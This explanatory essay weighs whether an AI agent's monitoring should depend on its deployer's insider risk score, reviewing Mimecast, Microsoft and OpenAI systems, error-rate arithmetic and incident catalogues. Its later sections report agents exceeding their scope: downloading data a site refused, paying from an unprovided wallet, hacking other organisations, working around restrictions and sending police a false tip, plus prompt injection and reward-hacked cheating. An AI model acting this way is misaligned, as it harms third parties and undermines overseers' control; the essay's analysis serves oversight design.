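# Should the Monitoring of an AI Agent Depend on the Risk Score of the Person Who Deployed It?

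## What does it mean to monitor an AI agent by its deployer's risk score?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools, accounts and data, with little or no human approval of each step. An organisation whose staff run such agents has to decide how closely to monitor each one. Security companies now offer to base this decision on a risk score, which is a number or level that rates how likely a person is to cause a security incident or be the route by which one happens. Under score-based monitoring, the higher the score of the person who deployed an agent, the more closely the organisation monitors the agent. The practice grew out of insider risk management, which deals with the chance of harm from someone with legitimate access, whether through malice, carelessness or a stolen account.

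Suppose two employees of one company ask the same agent to pull the same large set of customer records from the sales database. The agent does so in the same way and with the same permissions both times, but a security analyst reads the log of one run line by line and nobody reads the other. Bailey gives almost this example in *Mimecast extends data protection to the agentic enterprise*, which announces a product that chooses which run to flag. Maya is a finance leader with a clean history, David is a sales director who has been moving files to personal accounts, and the software flags David's agent for the analyst. Bailey's readers know about the files from the start, while a working analyst may at first see only a score above some threshold. Copied files can raise a score, but so can a sign-in from an unusual place, a job with wide access or a bad performance review.

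### The agent, its credentials and the person behind it

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, defines agents by their capacity to make autonomous decisions and act "with limited human supervision". *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, distinguishes chatbots, which produce text, from agents, which act on outside systems through steps the model determines as it runs. The person's instruction therefore doesn't fully determine what an agent does. While an employee who clicks "delete" has chosen that action, one who forwards a long email thread and asks the agent to deal with it has left most of the choices to the agent.

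The deploying person is the individual who sets up, starts or directs the agent, although in EU law "deployer" usually means the organisation. Often one employee does all three, but an engineer may build an agent that a timer starts every night and a dozen colleagues instruct in a shared chat channel. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* found no popular protocol for agents that serve a group of people with different permissions. A scoring policy for such an agent would have to use one person's score, the highest score or an average, and none of these is obviously right.

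Even when only one person deployed an agent, tracing an action to them depends on whose credentials the agent used. The quickest arrangement is for employees to give the agent their password, key or open session. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) describes insurers whose agents make claim decisions while logged in as human adjusters, and private equity firms whose assistants read deal documents with a partner's credentials. The log then lists only the human. It is easy to attach a risk score to that person, but no investigator can separate their acts from the agent's. If the agent malfunctions, or obeys instructions that an outsider hid in a document (prompt injection), the result goes on the employee's record. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* warns of the same confusion when agents run on an employee's computer under the local user account.

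Other organisations run agents under a shared service account that belongs to no individual, so the log may not identify anyone to score. Identity specialists prefer a third arrangement, in which the agent has its own identity and acts "on behalf of" a user. In the process that *AI Identity* (2026) describes, the agent sends an authorisation server its own credential and the user's token, a small digital pass. The server issues a new token with the user in one field and the agent in another, and any service that receives the token can check both. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, from delegation, which limits the authority each agent receives. Score-based monitoring needs identity binding. It fails when one agent passes work to a second, which passes it to a third, because, according to *AI Identity*,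 no production-ready standard lets every service along such a chain verify the human at its start.

*More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports on a survey of 228 IT and security professionals. It found that 52% of organisations used separate machine identities for agents, 43% used shared service accounts and 31% let agents operate under human identities, with many doing more than one of these. Overall, 68% could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the figures may overstate the problem. Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, which the company Strata commissioned, similarly found that only 28% could reliably trace agents' actions to a human or system across all their environments. Many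 employers that adopted score-based monitoring now could not tell whose score applies to much of what their agents do.

### What "monitoring intensity" can mean

Monitoring intensity covers how much of an agent's activity an organisation records, how much of that record people review and in what order, and how readily the organisation holds an action for approval or blocks it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) treated activity logs and real-time monitoring as separate measures. The separation matters because a risk score has different uses in recording, review and intervention, and an argument that holds for one may fail for another.

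Monitoring starts with recording what the agent does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the outcome of a meeting of researchers, companies and government institutes, recommends logging an agent's inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. The case for varying these logs by risk score looks weak, because storage usually costs far less than an analyst's time and nobody can recreate a missing log after an incident. An employer that kept thin logs on low scorers would also lose evidence that could show their scores were too low. Detailed logs do carry risks, since they hold prompts and private data and attract attackers. But an employer can reduce those risks by recording less about everybody or guarding the logs better, so they do little to justify recording more about high scorers alone.

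Monitoring is limited by how much reviewers can read. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) advises organisations to set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, and to plant known errors in the material under review to measure how many the reviewers catch. Once the load is capped, some runs go unread, so the organisation needs a way to choose which ones to read. It can use the deployer's risk score to order the queue. If the score wrongly singles out a harmless employee, the harm to her is usually modest, since a stranger reads her agent's log and finds nothing, and she may never hear of it. The benefit is also limited, because a reviewer who reads a log after the run cannot stop what the agent has already sent.

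Holding or blocking an action can stop it, so errors do the most harm here. Mimecast advertises this arrangement: "High-risk users receive tighter controls instantly; low-risk users maintain productivity." An employee rated high-risk waits for approvals that her colleagues do not need, and they can see her waiting.

Many agents ask the user to confirm a consequential step. This protects the user from the agent's mistakes, but a malicious user will simply confirm, and confirmation helps little when a thief controls the account. A hold triggered by the deployer's risk score therefore needs approval from a second person, who must come from the same scarce reviewers. NIST adds that people who get frequent requests learn to click "allow" by reflex. Many organisations currently base the level of review on the task instead. In one Cloud Security Alliance survey, 53% let agents run alone on low-risk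 tasks and had humans review higher-risk actions.

### What a risk score can measure

Risk scores vary as much as forms of monitoring do. Some are based on signs that an account has been compromised. Microsoft's detections, for example, include "impossible travel", which is activity from two places too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in time. A high score of this kind has little to do with the employee, who is the victim, and if the cause is a leaked password, a reset can clear it. Agents make these signals harder to interpret. The OpenID Foundation points out that anomaly detection is built on the assumption that each credential is used by one actor with steady habits, which no longer holds when an agent uses borrowed credentials.

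A score can also measure recorded conduct, such as copying company data to personal cloud storage. An investigator can check what the person, or an agent acting under the person's name, did. A company can record such conduct without scoring anyone. Microsoft explains that its software can log copying by an employee whom no risk policy covers, and that this employee gets no risk score.

Exposure through role and access is a separate kind of risk. Microsoft's *Manage the workflow with the insider risk management users dashboard* describes a view for "potential high impact users" and members of priority groups. A database administrator with a clean record could be in such a group from the first day, because an error or a stolen password would do more damage in that role. This exposure mostly reflects how bad an incident would be, and only partly how likely it is.

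A risk score can also reflect predicted disposition, a guess about what someone is inclined to do. Microsoft offers a policy template for "data leaks by risky users" whose triggers include personnel records of poor performance, a performance improvement plan or a change of job level. An older version of the template, in Microsoft's *Create insider risk management policies*, was called "Data leaks by disgruntled users" and drew on "disgruntlement indicators". The newer template keeps the personnel triggers and adds one based on the content of messages. According to a notice from Microsoft, administrators can also choose to assign an elevated risk level based on a resignation date alone, even though it is only a guess that the person leaving will steal anything.

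In practice, risk scores combine these measurements. Texas A&M's guide to the software, *Insider Risk Management*, lists sign-ins from new locations, mass downloads, resignation dates and visits to job sites in one table of inputs. The security company KnowBe4 builds its score from 316 indicators of human behaviour and, increasingly, agent activity, according to SiliconANGLE's sponsored article *Agents are a manager's dream for productivity* (2026). Combining the measurements may well improve prediction, since more information usually does. But an employee whose password was stolen can have the same score as one who has resigned, and an analyst cannot tell from the score alone which of them needs a password reset.

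### Counting a score's errors

Suppose 10,000 people deploy agents in a company, and 20 of them will cause harm through those agents in the coming year. These figures are invented to make the definitions concrete. The company flags everyone whose risk score is above a chosen threshold.

| | Will cause harm | Will not cause harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 499 | 515 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 9,481 | 9,485 |
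| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of the population that does the harmful thing in the period (here 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%). The true positive rate is the share of harmful people whom the score flags (16 of 20, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless people whom it flags (499 of 9,980, or 5%). The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are harmful (16 of 515, or about 3%).

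People often confuse the last two figures. A false positive rate of 5% sounds as if 95% of flagged people were guilty, and in this company 97% of them are harmless. The reason is that harmless people outnumber harmful ones by 499 to 1, so a small fraction of the large group swamps most of the small one. With *b* for the base rate, *t* for the true positive rate and *f* for the false positive rate, the positive predictive value is

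*tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*)) = 0.0016 / (0.0016 + 0.0499) ≈ 0.031.

Moving the line changes *t* and *f* together. A lower line would catch more of the 20 and flag more of the 9,980.

A risk score is calibrated if a given score means the same probability of harm in every group. If 3% of the salespeople who score 80 go on to cause harm, then 3% of the engineers who score 80 do too. Calibration doesn't require that probability to be large, so a perfectly calibrated "high risk" score can still mean a 3% chance of harm. It also doesn't guarantee equal error rates across groups with different base rates.

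### The short case on each side

The case for the policy is that it helps an analyst find more harmful people in the same time. If she has time to read the logs of 515 people's agents, she can expect to reach one of the 20 harmful people if she picks at random and 16 if she picks by score. The real advantage depends on how unevenly risk is distributed. According to Bailey, 8% of people account for roughly 80% of incidents. If so, a person in that group is about 46 times as incident-prone as a person outside it. The figure comes from a company that sells scores, and it is based on people identified after they caused incidents, which is much easier than identifying them beforehand. Still, a far smaller difference would make random review look wasteful.

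The argument against the policy starts with the other 499 people, because the policy treats a forecast about each of them as a fact. Their agents may have done exactly what their colleagues' agents did, but a 3% chance of harm becomes a "high-risk user" label, which can make an innocent log entry look suspicious to an analyst. Predicted disposition is the hardest case because the person has so little to rebut. An employee accused of copying a file can dispute that she did it, but she can't easily dispute that people with poor reviews leak data more often, even if she never would.

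A defender can reply that putting someone near the front of the review queue doesn't accuse them of anything, since some log has to be read first. This is a fair answer if the score only sets the order of review and the reviewer treats a flag as a reason to look. It is much less convincing if the score also delays one person's work while a colleague's identical request goes through.

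## Which systems already do this, and how do they work?

Security products already use risk ratings to decide what to review first and to block actions by people and their agents. Mimecast rates an agent's action by the record of the person behind it, which fully qualifies as score-based monitoring. Microsoft mostly rates people and agents separately. OpenAI lets people who prove their identity do more with its models, and restricts accounts whose recent requests look dangerous. Most of the public information comes from the companies themselves, so it covers the design of these systems much better than their effectiveness.

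### Mimecast's Agent Risk Center

Mimecast opened Agent Risk Center as a beta on 31 July 2026. Customers of Incydr, its software for catching data theft by insiders, can opt in. Agent Risk Center gets its data from monitoring software that these customers already run on employees' computers and in their browsers. According to Bailey, Agent Risk Center lists the AI applications in use, the connections that let agents reach systems such as GitHub and Salesforce, and what employees paste or upload into AI tools. It links each of these to an employee.

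The score is meant to distinguish between identical actions by different people's agents, such as Maya's and David's. Mimecast writes in a notice to customers that agents are tied to people "from day one" but that its risk scoring "will separate" the two actions. The beta may therefore have opened with the links but not yet the scoring. Neither announcement gives a formula for the score or lists the behaviours that affect it.

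A flag sends the action to an analyst. Mimecast also sells the AI Rulebook, a set of rules that a company can use to block an AI tool or nudge people towards an approved one. A rule can cover the whole company, a department or a single employee, so an employee can lose access to a tool as well as have their actions reviewed.

It is unclear how much human attention a flag gets. Bailey writes that analysts investigate hundreds and sometimes thousands of alerts a month, and that more than half of Incydr teams spend under four hours a week on the whole programme. A team that spent four hours a week on 300 alerts a month would have about three and a half minutes for each, although teams with that many alerts may well spend longer. Mimecast addresses this with another AI agent, which sorts the alerts so that analysts can start with the ones that need a human, recommends what to do next, and explains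 each recommendation to the analyst. Mimecast doesn't describe any explanation for David, any date when his old file transfers stop counting, or any way for him to appeal.

Mimecast's *Securing the agentic enterprise*, a white paper for security managers, explains the reasoning behind the design: agents inherit a person's credentials, access rights and risk profile by default, so "a high-risk user creates a high-risk agent". But its stated goal is "independent controls at the agent layer", with permissions that cover only what the task requires. The closer a company came to that goal, the less the deployer's score would matter. If David's agent could open only the customer account it was working on, it couldn't export the whole database, whatever David had done before.

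The white paper also recommends a baseline of normal behaviour for each agent, and one of its cases shows why a company might want one. An employee's agent, which had a research task and the employee's credentials, copied the organisation's entire OneDrive to an outside storage account. It kept running for months after the employee left, until an unusual volume of requests to other software set off an alert. By then the employee's own record had presumably stopped changing, so a risk score based on it would have helped little.

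Ranking by personal record would also help a thief who stole Maya's password, because her clean history would move the thief's activity down the queue, unless the theft itself left signs in her profile.

### Microsoft's ratings of people and agents

Microsoft uses Entra ID Protection, part of its service for managing logins, to look for stolen accounts. The software learns an agent's normal activity and flags departures from it. Microsoft lists six detections, most of which concern the agent's own behaviour, such as a spike in sign-ins or failed attempts to reach data it has no permission for. But one, "sign-in by risky user", raises an agent's risk when the agent signs in on behalf of someone Entra already rates as risky. A risky rating means that an attacker has probably taken over the person's account, so David, who copies files under his own login, would not count as risky.

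All six detections currently run offline, after the sign-in, so an agent may already have acted by the time its rating rises. Even then, Microsoft warns, Entra keeps issuing the tokens that let the agent into other systems unless the organisation has set up a Conditional Access policy that uses the rating. With such a policy, Entra refuses the tokens, which blocks the agent rather than monitoring it more closely. If a dozen colleagues share an agent and a thief takes over one of their accounts, the block stops the agent for all twelve.

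Microsoft keeps the detections for up to 90 days but does not say when the rating itself expires. An administrator can mark the agent as safe, dismiss the risk or disable the agent. Each agent must also have a sponsor, a person or group accountable for it, who can authorise suspending it during an incident. Only administrators can clear the risk, and Microsoft describes no way for sponsors or users to appeal a rating, though the sponsor seems a natural choice to dispute a wrong one.

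A different product, Purview, which protects company data, handles conduct like David's. Its Adaptive Protection feature assigns employees a minor, moderate or elevated risk level based on their recorded activity. Under the quick setup described in Microsoft's *Help dynamically mitigate risks with Adaptive Protection*, one high-severity activity puts an employee at the minor level, two put them at the moderate level, and three high-severity sequences put them at the elevated level. A sequence is a chain of steps, such as downloading files, renaming them and sending them out. Purview groups activity by day, so 20 downloads from one site in a day count once.

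Employers can change these conditions. They can tie the levels to alerts instead, so that a single high-severity alert puts someone at the elevated level. They can also base the levels on any of Microsoft's policy templates, including the one for "risky users" that draws on poor performance reviews. A bad review could then determine whether Purview starts scoring an employee at all, though her level would still depend on what she did afterwards.

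By default, Purview counts the past seven days of activity, and a risk level lasts seven days. Employers can set either period from 5 to 30 days. Under the defaults, an employee whose level became elevated on a Monday would return to normal the following Monday, unless she met the conditions again during the week, which would extend the period by another seven days. The level ends early if an analyst dismisses the alert or closes the case, unless an administrator has turned this feature off. An employee whom the analyst has cleared then keeps her level until it expires.

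At the minor and moderate levels, the quick setup only logs attempts to share sensitive data. At the elevated level it blocks them in email, in Teams chats and on the employee's computer, and a further rule can block her from Office applications altogether. Microsoft starts all these rules in a test mode that blocks nobody, so someone at the employee's company has to decide to enforce them. For 120 days, Purview also keeps anything an elevated employee deletes from her mailbox or from shared storage, even though her level may be gone within a week.

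The insider risk software shows analysts pseudonyms by default. Real names appear in Conditional Access, which controls logins, and in alerts from data loss prevention, the part of Purview that blocks sharing. So the employee's real name becomes visible at about the point where her risk level starts to interfere with her work.

Purview can now assign these levels to agents too, but Microsoft does not describe passing a person's level on to that person's agents. Microsoft's *Insider risk management for agents* describes a separate score for agents "based on agentic activities". Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls* explains that administrators must add an agent to a policy by name, as they would a user, because agents don't inherit coverage by default. Microsoft's *Insider risk management for risky agents* (2025) announced one exception, a policy that automatically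 covers agents on the company's Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry platforms. That policy also scores agents on what they do, and it lists them separately from users.

If David's agent had its own identity, it would therefore start with a clean record in Purview, however many files David had copied. David's level could still affect his own use of AI, because Microsoft's Edge browser can use an employee's level to decide how strictly to protect data when the employee works with an AI application. Microsoft also counts risky prompts towards that level. An agent that ran under David's login would presumably add to his record and face the same blocks. The result depends on how the company set up the agent's credentials, which has little to do with how dangerous the agent or David is.

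### OpenAI's verified users and suspended accounts

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber deals with requests that can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which launched the programme in February, gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A developer might ask this to repair a program, and an attacker to break into it. Restrictions on such requests had hindered legitimate security work, so OpenAI relaxed them for people who could show who they were and what they wanted the model for. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

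The programme is now part of OpenAI's security suite, Daybreak, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is open to individuals and organisations, and reduces refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol for defensive work like malware analysis. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards at this tier. Daybreak Red, which individuals cannot apply for, also reduces refusals on Astra and adds specialised models such as GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates as critical for cybersecurity risk, requires an additional approval.

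An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and use a physical security key, so that a stolen password alone isn't enough to get in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that Persona checks applicants' government ID and that OpenAI considers other signals, such as the health of their device. OpenAI also weighs the intended use, "risk considerations" and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Approval therefore depends partly on a judgement about the applicant, though OpenAI does not give them a risk score.

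Approved users still have to turn on the reduced refusals. They keep them as long as they meet the requirements, and an individual who no longer has a security key can lose access and have to verify again. OpenAI sometimes lets rejected applicants attempt verification again, but its support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected Blue users, apologised and invited them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

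Trusted Access mainly changes what a model will help with, and has much less effect on how closely anyone monitors the agent. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* tells developers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to check each proposed action against the approved scope, hold ambiguous actions for human review, and refuse to proceed if no review is available. It makes no exception for verified developers.

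OpenAI has a separate set of safeguards that restrict people because of their recent requests. Its systems look for suspicious cybersecurity activity in traffic to its most capable cyber models, and OpenAI may suspend access when the activity passes certain thresholds. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends that organisations that build products on its models send a safety identifier, a stable code for the end user, with each request. The organisation can make the code by hashing the user's email address, so that OpenAI does not receive a name.

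If a firm sends OpenAI an identifier for each user, OpenAI can suspend only the user who misbehaves, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may suspend the whole organisation. For example, if a firm that sends no identifiers sells a coding assistant to 5,000 developers and one of them uses it to attack other people's servers, the other 4,999 could lose the assistant too. The restriction lasts seven days, and anyone who thinks it is a mistake can ask support to lift it sooner.

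When OpenAI sees suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, it may first delay the user's answers while it runs further checks. If it is highly confident that the user broke its rules, it blocks the user's identifier, and it says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". A mistaken block could be worse for the user than any measure in Mimecast's or Microsoft's published designs, although it should also require much stronger evidence than a raised risk score.

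OpenAI's account-level checks come closest to score-based monitoring. OpenAI says that if an account sends many potentially risky requests about cybersecurity or biology, it may run extra automated checks on every request from that account to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, whatever the subject. A researcher who spent the morning analysing malware could then wait longer for help with a spreadsheet in the afternoon. The checks have no fixed length, and new risky requests can extend them. Users can report a mistake, but this doesn't immediately remove the checks. For formal warnings and suspensions, OpenAI emails users an appeal link but doesn't promise to restore access.

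### Rewarding verification and penalising a score

Verified access and risk scores both lead companies to treat people differently when they make the same request. The main difference is that someone who never applies for Daybreak keeps the standard access that most customers have, as does an applicant refused by mistake. An employee given a high risk score by mistake, however, loses something her colleagues still have, even though she never applied for anything.

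An applicant also knows that OpenAI is assessing her and provides much of the evidence herself. If her security key is the wrong type, she can buy another. An employee may not know that she has a risk score, let alone which of her actions raised it.

However, verification reveals less about what a person will do. A malicious security engineer can have a valid passport and a good security key. Verification makes her easier to trace if she misuses the model, which may deter her, and the key helps keep thieves out of her account. OpenAI still needs to monitor verified users, and it does. An employer would gain even less from checking identities, because it already knows who its employees are. It would have to reward something else, such as completing training or using an agent that has passed a security test.

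Withholding a reward can also amount to a penalty if the standard treatment is bad enough. Daybreak isn't available in every region, so a security tester in the wrong country may have to work without tools that her competitors use. An employer could also slow down everybody's agents and then exempt the staff it trusts. The other employees would be no better off than if the employer had given them a high risk score.

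The table lists Microsoft's two products separately and also separates OpenAI's access programme from its safeguards. "None stated" means the company's descriptions of the product include no such limit or appeal.

| System | What it rates | What changes | For how long | Who can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimecast Agent Risk Center | An agent's action, weighed by the deploying person's record | Which actions analysts see first; blocks and nudges, down to one employee | None stated | None stated |
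| Microsoft Entra ID Protection | An agent's sign-ins, including those for a user whose account is probably compromised | Only the record, unless the organisation adds a policy that blocks risky agents | No expiry stated; detections stay on file for up to 90 days | Administrators can clear the risk; no appeal stated for users |
| Microsoft Purview Adaptive Protection | Recorded activity of a person or an agent, each on its own record | Logging at minor and moderate; blocks and 120-day copies of deleted files at elevated | 7 days by default, longer if the conditions recur | Analysts can dismiss the alert and administrators can end the level; no appeal stated for employees |
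| OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber | Identity, account security, intended use and risk | Fewer refusals; specialised models for approved organisations | While the user or organisation remains eligible | Applicants can sometimes retry or reapply; support cannot override a refusal |
| OpenAI account and API safeguards | Recent requests from a user, account or organisation | Extra checks, delays, suspension or a block | 7 days for a cyber suspension; variable for account checks; no way to unblock an identifier | Users and organisations, through support or an appeal link |

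## How much of an agent's risk comes from the person who deployed it?

A deployer's risk score can only help with incidents that something about that person could have predicted. It can often help when the deployer is malicious or careless, and sometimes when a thief has taken over their account. It can do very little about prompt injection, where an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads, or about an agent that misjudges what it is allowed to do. Public records from 2026 suggest that most incidents outside research demonstrations involved no attacker, but the records are too patchy to show how many incidents a score could have predicted.

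### Five sources of incidents

Companies built risk scores to catch malicious deployers. An employee who plans to take the customer list to a competitor may copy smaller files first, which raises his score and gives an analyst a reason to read his agent's log. The score doesn't help if stealing the list is the first thing he does wrong. Agents may make that more common, because an agent can collect in one session what once took an employee weeks of conspicuous downloading.

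A careless deployer might paste confidential data into an agent, give it more access than the task needs, or approve its steps without reading them. Markovic (2026), in *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*, reports an O'Reilly survey in which security teams worried more about employees leaking data through AI tools than about AI phishing and other attacks. The teams may be wrong about how often such leaks happen. Still, people tend to repeat careless habits, so a record of them should help predict future carelessness. But much carelessness leaves no record. Pasting a client list into a chatbot can trigger an alert, but telling an agent to "clean up the old files" breaks no rule, and nobody would record it as careless until the agent had deleted the wrong files.

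A risk score based on unusual sign-ins can rise once a thief logs in to a stolen account, but predicting the theft is harder. Someone who often falls for simulated phishing emails is presumably an easier target, but attackers also choose people for what their accounts can access.

The person's caution matters less in prompt injection. A phishing test measures whether an employee can recognise a fake message, which helps little if her agent opens the message for her. Exposure still varies from person to person, depending on how much outside material their agents read. A recruiter whose agent reads strangers' CVs all day is more exposed than an accountant whose agent reads only internal ledgers. An employer could add this exposure to the score, but that would rate the job rather than the person, and every recruiter would get the same addition.

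The agent's own misjudgments come largely from the model and its training, so they can affect anyone who uses that model. The deployer still has some influence through the task, instructions and access they give the agent.

Many incidents have more than one source. If an engineer gives an agent unnecessary write access to a live database and the agent deletes the data, both have made a mistake. Even a company that can read the model's reasoning may struggle to say whose fault an action was. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes a system that reviews agents' reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. According to OpenAI, a flag is a reason to review the agent's actions, not proof that the user broke a rule or that the agent disobeyed. An employer that added every such flag to the user's risk score would blame some employees for what their agents did.

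### What the incident counts show

No public catalogue appears to count all five sources separately. The closest is *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which classifies 199 incidents by root cause. These include 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated and 72 incidents that happened in the wild. Prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 demonstrations but only 2 of the 72 incidents in the wild, 62 of which had no attacker.

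That leaves eight incidents in the wild, or 11%, that involved an attacker but not prompt injection. If the researchers counted malicious deployers as attackers, malicious deployers and account thieves together caused at most those eight. Some of the eight may have had other causes, such as a software tool that someone had tampered with.

The 62 incidents without an attacker are harder to divide between deployer and agent, because a careless deployer may have caused some of them. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* attributes harm in practice mostly to the agents' own decisions, but an agent's bad decision may follow from a careless instruction. The deployer had clearly taken care in eight of the catalogue's incidents, where the agent broke an explicit rule from its user, such as a ban on changing code. One of the researchers checked 30 incidents chosen at random and agreed with the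 labelled root cause in all of them. This suggests the labels are consistent, but a reader from outside the team would have been a stronger test.

The larger problem is which incidents become public. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of agent-related events from 2022 to 2026. In 336 of them a generative AI system acted, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that this percentage reflects how they compiled the records and does not measure the risk of using agents. The same caution applies to any estimate of how much of the risk comes from the deployer.

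Some incident collections exclude malicious deployers by design. The data security company Cyera, in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Employers also have little reason to announce that an employee used an agent to steal from them, and those that disclose the theft may record it as an ordinary data leak. Malicious deployers therefore probably account for a larger share of incidents than public records suggest.

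Surveys show that agent incidents are common but don't show what causes them. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that about two thirds of enterprises in a survey by the research firm EMA had seen an agent go beyond its intended scope. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Trellix surveyed 600 security chiefs and found insider risk from AI agents at 95% of companies. Both figures count companies with a problem, so a company where one careless employee caused every incident would count the same as one where the agents went wrong for everybody.

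### When the agent misjudges its task

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes all 19 as misalignment, meaning that a model failed to follow instructions or did something its developers had not authorised and would not have wanted. One internal model working on a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. Another made a payment during a test from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it.

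The employees who started these runs had set a research task and a test, which would not raise anyone's risk score at an AI company. Their scores would not have risen soon afterwards either, because the payment took place on 26 June and OpenAI did not discover it until September.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks that automated graders had rewarded successful cheating during earlier training, and that this may explain a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. If he is right, a model trained this way could cheat whether the employee who deployed it is careful or careless. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity linked to its models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

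Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar cases involving the company's Claude models, such as submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. In one, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, one of which belonged to the police. An employee's history is unlikely to have predicted this. A reviewer might have worried about the assignment, though, because it let an agent act on real websites that nobody had chosen.

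Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. This suggests monitoring for sessions in which an agent has met an obstacle, which can happen to any deployer's agent.

An agent's behaviour can vary even when the deployer stays the same. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran an evaluation 43 times in which it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the runs the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. A risk score for AISI's testers would have been the same for all 43 runs, so a reviewer could not have used it to find those nine.

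However, the deployer's choices did matter. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it usually did in such tests at the time, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models were off. Set-up also mattered in the four incidents that Anthropic examines in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left it online.

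All four incidents took place in evaluations built by one outside partner. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. This supports scoring deployers, because a score works only if incidents cluster around particular deployers. But the score would have had to rate the partner's test environments, since a rating of its employees' conduct might have missed the fault completely. The score would also have come too late, because Anthropic found all four incidents by searching old transcripts.

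### The Binance theft

In October 2026 hackers stole more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, with the help of one of its own AI tools. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports Binance's account of the attack. In September the hackers approached one of its engineers through a job-hunting platform, put him through fake interviews and got him to download malicious software as an "assignment". On 20 October they reached the internal AI tool through his computer and used the tool to compromise the computers of two other engineers. Nine days later they carried out the theft from one of those two computers, using credentials stolen from the other engineer.

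The malicious download probably would not have raised Engineer B's score much, because his computer's security software did not detect it. The score might still have risen because some insider risk software counts visits to job sites, on the theory that people who are leaving may take data with them. An analyst following up on that flag would have been looking for files that B was taking out of the company, but might have noticed something odd in the AI tool's log. However, the same signal would flag everyone else who was looking for a job. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that it "should come as no surprise" that employees interview on company time.

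Engineer A did have a compromise on record. In June he had clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a fake version of a common developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials. By October, many risk scores would no longer have included the incident. Microsoft's Adaptive Protection, for instance, covers at most the previous 30 days. Dropping the incident would also have seemed fair, because Binance had apparently fixed the problem.

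But the hackers had learned from the June attack what work A and his colleagues did, which made the whole team a more attractive target, including people who had never clicked on anything malicious. Nothing in Muncaster's report suggests that Engineer C had done anything unusual before the hackers reached his machine. The engineers' access to the company's wallets would have given Binance more reason to watch their sessions closely than their conduct would have.

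### How many incidents would the score catch?

Suppose a firm can review 20% of its agent sessions, and its reviewers recognise every incident they read. If it chooses sessions at random, it catches 20% of incidents. Person-driven incidents are those caused by a malicious or careless deployer or a stolen account, and agent-driven incidents are those caused by prompt injection or the agent's own misjudgment. Now suppose that agent-driven incidents are equally likely in every session, that 8% of staff cause 80% of person-driven incidents, as Mimecast's figures imply, and that the firm's score identifies exactly those people.

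If everyone runs the same number of sessions, reviewing all of the high scorers' sessions uses 8 of the firm's 20 percentage points. The other 12 cover about 13% of the remaining sessions (12 / 92). The firm therefore catches all of the 80% of person-driven incidents that high scorers cause, and 13% of the rest:

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.13 ≈ 0.83.

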